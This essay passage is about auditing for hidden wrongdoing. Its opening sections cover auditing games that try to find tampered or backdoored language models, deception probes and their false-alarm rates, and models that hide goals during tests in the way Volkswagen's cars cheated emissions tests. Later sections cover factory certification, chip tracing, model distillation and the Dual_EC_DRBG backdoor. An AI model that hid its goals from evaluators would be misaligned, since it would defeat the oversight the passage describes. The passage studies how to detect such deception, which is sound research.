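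Real investigators would also start with less information than most of these experiments provide. In the auditing games of *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), investigators had to work out which of two similar models somebody had tampered with. The methods that worked on language models needed hints about the hidden behaviour. Another group trained models to encourage extreme acts in support of a particular politician, but only in narrow circumstances. Auditors using outside methods found this more often when they already knew which politician, but still mostly failed.

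### Proving that a model has no hidden goal

Regulators increasingly want assurance that a model has no hidden goals. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks. They argue that many of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden goals or won't escape control, yet accept test results and company documents as that evidence. A model that hid its goal during tests would pass them, just as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by lowering their emissions while being tested.

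They apply this only to some claims. They think behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to measure its bias, but that ruling out deception or hidden objectives requires evidence from inside the model. Outside testers rarely have the access to gather that evidence. California's law shows how the gap between the evidence needed and outsiders' access to it can widen. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have had outside parties assess safety. Its successor, SB-53, still addresses catastrophic risk but relies on companies to disclose information and report incidents.

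Seth and Sankarapu want developers to let testers use methods such as *probes*, simple programs that learn to recognise a property from a model's internal activity. They cite a study in which probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

A probe that catches 97% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones has a likelihood ratio of nearly 100, but its practical value depends on how common deception is. If 100 answers in a million are deceptive, the probe will catch 97 of them and also flag 9,999 honest answers, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to examine more closely.

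The error rate may also be much higher outside the study. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on entirely honest text, and the probes raised false alarms. A probe may have learned to detect things that often accompany deception in its training examples, such as villainous characters or talk of high stakes. Gupta and colleagues also cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which methods for explaining networks found plausible mechanisms in networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

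Measurements of behaviour can be unreliable too. Researchers often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are misaligned. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. When they trained a model only on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A study that reports a rate of 6% after training a model on something harmful may therefore have found only what any unusual training would produce.

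Both sides of this dispute concede more than the titles of their papers suggest. Seth and Sankarapu say the study of models' internal workings is not yet mature enough to close the gap. Gupta and colleagues don't reject research on deception or hidden goals, but they want the evidence to match the claim, so that a claim about what causes a behaviour rests on experiments that change the supposed cause. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider safety measures based on behaviour too weak against sophisticated deception, but they also list false confidence from partial understanding among the dangers of looking inside.

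An unreliable method can still be useful if somebody has measured its error rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method for examining a model's internals detects eight out of ten planted objectives and raises a false alarm on one in ten models that have no hidden objective. If it finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model has a hidden objective are divided by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. A regulator who had put the probability at 10% could lower it to about 2.4%. But if the method would detect only two in ten of the objectives that arise naturally, finding nothing would lower the probability only to 9%. Nobody yet knows which detection rate is closer to the truth, because researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on objectives that they planted themselves.

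## Supply-chain audits: certificates, traced parts and unexplained numbers

A clothing brand in Germany can't watch a factory in Pakistan, so it depends on auditors who visit and may issue a certificate. Brands have relied for decades on auditors whose error rates nobody had measured. A regulator who accepted a clean report on an AI model's hidden goals would be in much the same position. Investigators can also start from the finished product, take it apart and trace the parts to their makers. Some parts are hard to trace. For a quarter of a century, nobody could explain the origin of certain numbers used to protect much of the web, and some people took this as a sign that somebody had something to hide.

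### The factory that passed

On 20 August 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi obtained an SA8000 certificate. The certificate meant that the factory had met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*). Twenty-two days later the factory burned and more than 250 workers died. *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the labour rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, summarises an official report on the fire. The building had no fire alarms, and two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

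The locked exits prove the certificate wrong, because the standard forbids them. The fire alone would not, since a safe factory can burn. Who or what started the fire is a separate question, and courts have disagreed about it. Jahanzaib Abbasi (2026), in *SC dismisses Sindh govt's review pleas in Baldia factory fire case*, reports that a Pakistani high court ruled the fire arson in 2023 and upheld two death sentences. The Supreme Court acquitted both men in June 2026 and refused in October to reconsider. According to Aamir Abbasi, in *Pakistan Supreme Court acquits MQM men sentenced to death*, the Supreme Court had observed that investigators produced no evidence that chemicals started the fire.

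Arson would explain the fire but not why people couldn't get out. ECCHR's *The KiK/Pakistan case in Germany* describes a computer simulation in which a few more exits, usable stairs and clear signs would have saved many lives. ECCHR is a legal organisation that backed survivors who sued KiK, the German retailer that bought from the factory, so it was not neutral. But the official findings support the same conclusion.

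Several organisations were involved in certifying the factory. A New York non-profit owned the standard, and a sister body accredited the firms that certify factories. One of these firms, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, RINA never visited the factory and left the inspection to an unaccredited subcontractor known for approving an unusually large share of factories in Pakistan.

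How much a certificate reveals about a factory's safety depends on how often the inspector refuses dangerous factories. If a hypothetical inspector passes 98% of safe factories and 10% of dangerous ones, a safe factory is 9.8 times as likely to be certified as a dangerous one. If the inspector instead passes 90% of dangerous factories, the ratio falls to about 1.1 and the certificate is almost no evidence of safety. A high approval rate is a good reason to recheck a sample of the approvals, though it does not prove that the inspector is lax, because perhaps only well-run factories apply.

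Managers may also have prepared the factory for the visit, as Volkswagen prepared its cars for emissions tests. Survivors recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors about their working conditions. A manager can unlock an exit for a day, but hiding a mezzanine or the lack of an alarm system is much harder, so deception probably can't explain everything the inspectors missed. *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) says SA8000 certification follows an audit of policies, procedures and documentation, so a factory with excellent documents could be certified even if its exits were usually locked.

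RINA faced a complaint under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA maintained that it had followed the accreditation rules. If RINA was right, the problem was larger than one bad visit, because the same rules governed other certificates. Outsiders can't check whether RINA followed the rules, because it said in a response published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it could not release the audit report for legal reasons. The Italy National Contact Point (2020), the government office that handled the complaint, recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture "without any implication in terms of liability" and check more carefully in high-risk countries.

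Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* records KiK's statement that an independent firm had audited the factory four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. Repeating an audit until it comes out clean is a weak test. If each audit has an even chance of missing a locked exit, the chance that at least one of four misses it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. It is also possible that the factory fixed its faults and then let them return.

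### What changes an auditor's findings

One terrible case shows that a certificate can be wrong, but not how often this happens. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides broader evidence. It uses records from one of the world's largest auditing companies to analyse 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

They had no independent record of conditions in the factories. Instead they compared audits of the same factory by different teams under different arrangements. Their model treats the expected number of violations as

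e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + a constant for that factory)

where each x describes the audit, such as who paid for it. The factory's constant absorbs whatever stays the same about the place. A coefficient of −0.08 multiplies the expected count by e^−0.08, or 0.92, so it means 8% fewer violations. The average audit reported 6.5.

| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | −0.6 |
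| An auditor had inspected the factory before | −0.3 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | almost +0.5 |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | +0.14 |
| No advance notice | +0.2, possibly due to chance |

Who pays for an audit has a smaller effect than critics of auditing might expect. Scott Nova, who ran a monitoring group in Washington, told Walsh and Greenhouse after the Karachi fire that corporate-funded monitoring "cannot and will not protect workers". The 8% figure does not test that claim, because the buyers who paid for the other audits were also companies, and they too may prefer not to hear of problems.

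Surprise audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced audits, which gave factories several weeks to prepare. That is a smaller difference than the survivors' accounts would suggest. The estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to about half a violation, so it doesn't show that notice makes no difference. Even a surprise visit gives some warning, because auditors arrive at the gate first and a manager may need only a few minutes to unlock a door.

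Short and colleagues also found that auditors reported 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. The factories may have become safer, but the same decline would appear if their managers had learned what auditors look at.

A comparison between auditors can't detect violations they all miss. It also counts every violation equally, whether it's a blocked or locked exit or an inadequate first-aid kit, so a change of 0.6 could be trivial or could include a potentially fatal hazard.

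An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) came closer to the truth because other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The researchers gave a random group of factories pollution auditors whom the factories neither chose nor paid, and who knew their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. The reform changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement was due to the change in payment, but it does show that the old audits were badly wrong.

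Such rechecking is more informative than another disaster. *Garment worker tragedies* (2025), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), argues for moving beyond audits after a fire in Bangladesh killed 16 workers in a locked building. That factory had no fire safety clearance, so the fire is a good reason to close uninspected factories but little evidence of how well audits work.

### Western chips in Russian weapons

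In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. Most came from American companies. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones, later examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024. The group recorded more than 290 foreign components and linked about three-quarters of them to companies based in the United States.

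A chip in a missile proves that some route from the manufacturer to the missile existed. Manufacturers often stamp chips with the week of production, which can narrow down the route because a missile cannot be older than its newest part. The investigators used these marks to conclude that the North Korean missile could not have been assembled before March 2023, so its electronics could not all have come from an old stockpile.

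The same chip is very weak evidence that its maker wanted it there. Companies sell ordinary chips by the million through distributors, who sell to other distributors, so a maker's products could easily end up in the wreckage whether it secretly welcomed military customers or tried to avoid them. The American share is also less striking than it looks, because American companies account for about half of the world's chip sales and their chips would be prominent in washing machines too. Finding a company's product inside a system does not establish that the company worked with whoever built the system, as with the inactive Face++ code in the Xinjiang police app.

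Sales records can be better evidence. Suppose investigators trace several chips to one distributor in Hong Kong and warn the manufacturer. If the manufacturer keeps supplying that distributor when it could stop at little cost, it probably accepts where the chips are going.

### The die inside Huawei's processor

A chip made to order allows stronger conclusions than one from a catalogue. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from China's Huawei. The silicon die that carries its circuits came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. American export rules had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020, and many observers had assumed that a Chinese factory made the processor.

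Each manufacturer's process leaves distinctive dimensions and layers in the silicon, so a close examination can identify the factory with very little doubt, but not the customer. Identifying the customer required TSMC's order records, which showed that the die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American government. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

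In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on a trade blacklist. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of more than a billion dollars. American export law allows civil penalties without proof of intent, so the government did not have to show that TSMC knew who the real customer was.

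It is fairer to ask whether TSMC should have guessed than to ask the same of a company that makes catalogue chips, because a contract manufacturer receives the design before it makes anything. An order for a large AI processor from a little-known customer might have prompted more enquiries. That argument supports a charge of carelessness much better than a charge of wanting to help Huawei.

### Whose answers did a model learn from?

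AI companies now make similar accusations about models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The leading American companies forbid competitors to do this with their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT, which many users took as evidence that it had been distilled from ChatGPT, meaning trained on ChatGPT's answers. Distillation could well cause this mistake, but so might training on ordinary web pages, because by 2024 the web was full of text copied from ChatGPT. If 60% of distilled models and 40% of other models made the mistake (both numbers are invented), it would favor distillation by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

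DeepSeek itself gave the innocent explanation in material published with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It said that it had trained V3's base model on web pages and electronic books, and that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has an interest in being believed, but its explanation fits the slips about ChatGPT. If it is right, V3 did learn from ChatGPT, but indirectly, much as American chips end up in Russian missiles, and DeepSeek's staff may never have asked ChatGPT a question.

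Records of access are much better evidence than what a model calls itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical data. Anthropic competes with all three and the logs are its own, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If the logs are accurate, they show large-scale collection of answers, and a rival developer would have little apparent reason to collect so many except to train or test a model.

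Anthropic could also use the records to distinguish between the accused companies, which it could not have done from the models' answers. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, around 1% of the total. Neither figure shows how much the exchanges improved the resulting models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them.

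A company can also watermark its model's answers by making their choice of words follow a hidden statistical pattern. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained partly on watermarked text picks up detectable traces of the pattern. An honest developer's model is very unlikely to show these traces unless the watermarked text has spread across the web, so a match is far stronger evidence of copying than a model calling itself ChatGPT. A match would not show whether the developer collected the text directly or bought it from someone else.

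### A generator with room for a secret

Some parts of a cryptographic system are only numbers, which have no factory marks to trace. Two cases involve the US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks into other people's. The first is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the US standards agency, NIST, adopted in 2006. Encryption fails if an outsider can predict the random numbers it uses.

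The method uses an elliptic curve, a curve whose points one can add together, so that 3Q means Q + Q + Q. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, and at each step it computes

output = x(sQ)

next secret number = x(sP)

where x( ) is the first coordinate of a point. Working back from sQ to s is practically impossible, so the output seems safe to publish. But suppose that whoever supplied the points chose a number d and set P = dQ. Then

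sP = s(dQ) = d(sQ)

An eavesdropper who knows d can recover sQ from the output, multiply it by d to get the generator's next secret number, and then predict every later "random" number. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so recovering sQ requires trying about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007. They could not show that anyone knew d, and the points look the same whether or not anyone does. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, which described efforts to weaken encryption standards and pointed to this one. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

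The mathematics had shown that the design could hide a secret, and the documents made it likely that somebody had hidden one there. The design was suspicious even before the leak, because an honest author could easily have removed the doubt by deriving the points from a public formula, and few honest authors would leave such an opening in a standard once critics had described it.

### The seeds that came from a clock

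The second case looked similar for years. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, which now help to secure much of the web. A function called SHA-1 scrambles a 160-bit number, the "seed", and the result determines the shape of each curve. The scrambling prevented the designers from choosing a curve directly, but they could have tried seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only they knew about. The NSA supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification", as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) puts it.

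Unexplained seeds are weak evidence of a backdoor. An agency that had planted one would certainly not explain its seeds, but an honest agency might easily fail to explain them too, because it is secretive by habit or because nobody in 1997 thought the question important enough to write down the answer. Suppose an honest agency would leave its seeds unexplained 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, which raises a suspicion of 5% to about 6%. As far as anyone can tell, NIST itself was not hiding anything. When a researcher asked for its records on the seeds, it replied that it had none, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

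Cook thinks the suspicion was reasonable because Dual_EC_DRBG gave people a reason to start from a higher figure than 5%. But everyone could see how a secret number would break that generator, whereas nobody had found a weakness in the curves that the seeds could have been chosen to exploit.

The best available explanation came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who died in 2023. He remembered scrambling a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People searched for the sentence, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the sentence. The model found the answer in under half an hour. The earlier searches had failed because the numbers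 did not come from a sentence.

The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes a program he wrote to check this. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd 20-byte candidate from the generator became the seed.

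Coincidence can't explain the match. There are about 2²⁶ seconds in 1997 and 1998, and the published seeds all appear within about the first 2¹³ candidates after a starting time, so there are about 2³⁹ possible seeds. A random 160-bit number would be among them with probability about 2⁻¹²¹. Anyone can rerun the calculation without having to trust Anthropic, the NSA or Solinas's memory.

The discovery also limits how much the NSA could have manipulated the curves. Valsorda generously supposes that it could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed. That gives 2²⁶ × 2⁴ = 2³⁰ choices, or about a billion. A feared attack that two cryptographers described in 2017 needed 2⁷⁰ choices. If only one curve in 2⁶⁰ had a secret weakness, a billion attempts would have about one chance in a billion of finding one.

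The arithmetic is less reassuring if the weakness is common. If one curve in a million were weak, a billion attempts would turn up about a thousand. Valsorda answers this possibility with a 2015 argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that public researchers would hardly have missed such a weakness for so long. Their argument is plausible, but it depends on the quality of the public research, not on the limited time available for the search.

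People expected the seeds to come from an English sentence, a joke about a pay rise. That would have sounded innocent, but it would have been less reassuring than the true explanation, because whoever wrote the sentence could have chosen among many versions of it. Ten words with thirty alternatives each, followed by a number up to a million, allow about 2⁶⁹ versions, almost enough for the feared attack. Yet the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) predicted that "nobody serious" would worry about the seeds any more once someone found such a sentence.

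One seed from a less popular family of curves and most of the curves' starting points are still unexplained, according to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026). In Valsorda's reconstruction, 21 seeds passed the known tests, but the standards contain only ten of them. P-256 came from the second acceptable seed of its run, and nobody knows why the first wasn't used. Valsorda suggests a bug in the software of the time. The estimate of 2³⁰ choices already allows for somebody having skipped the unused seeds on purpose.
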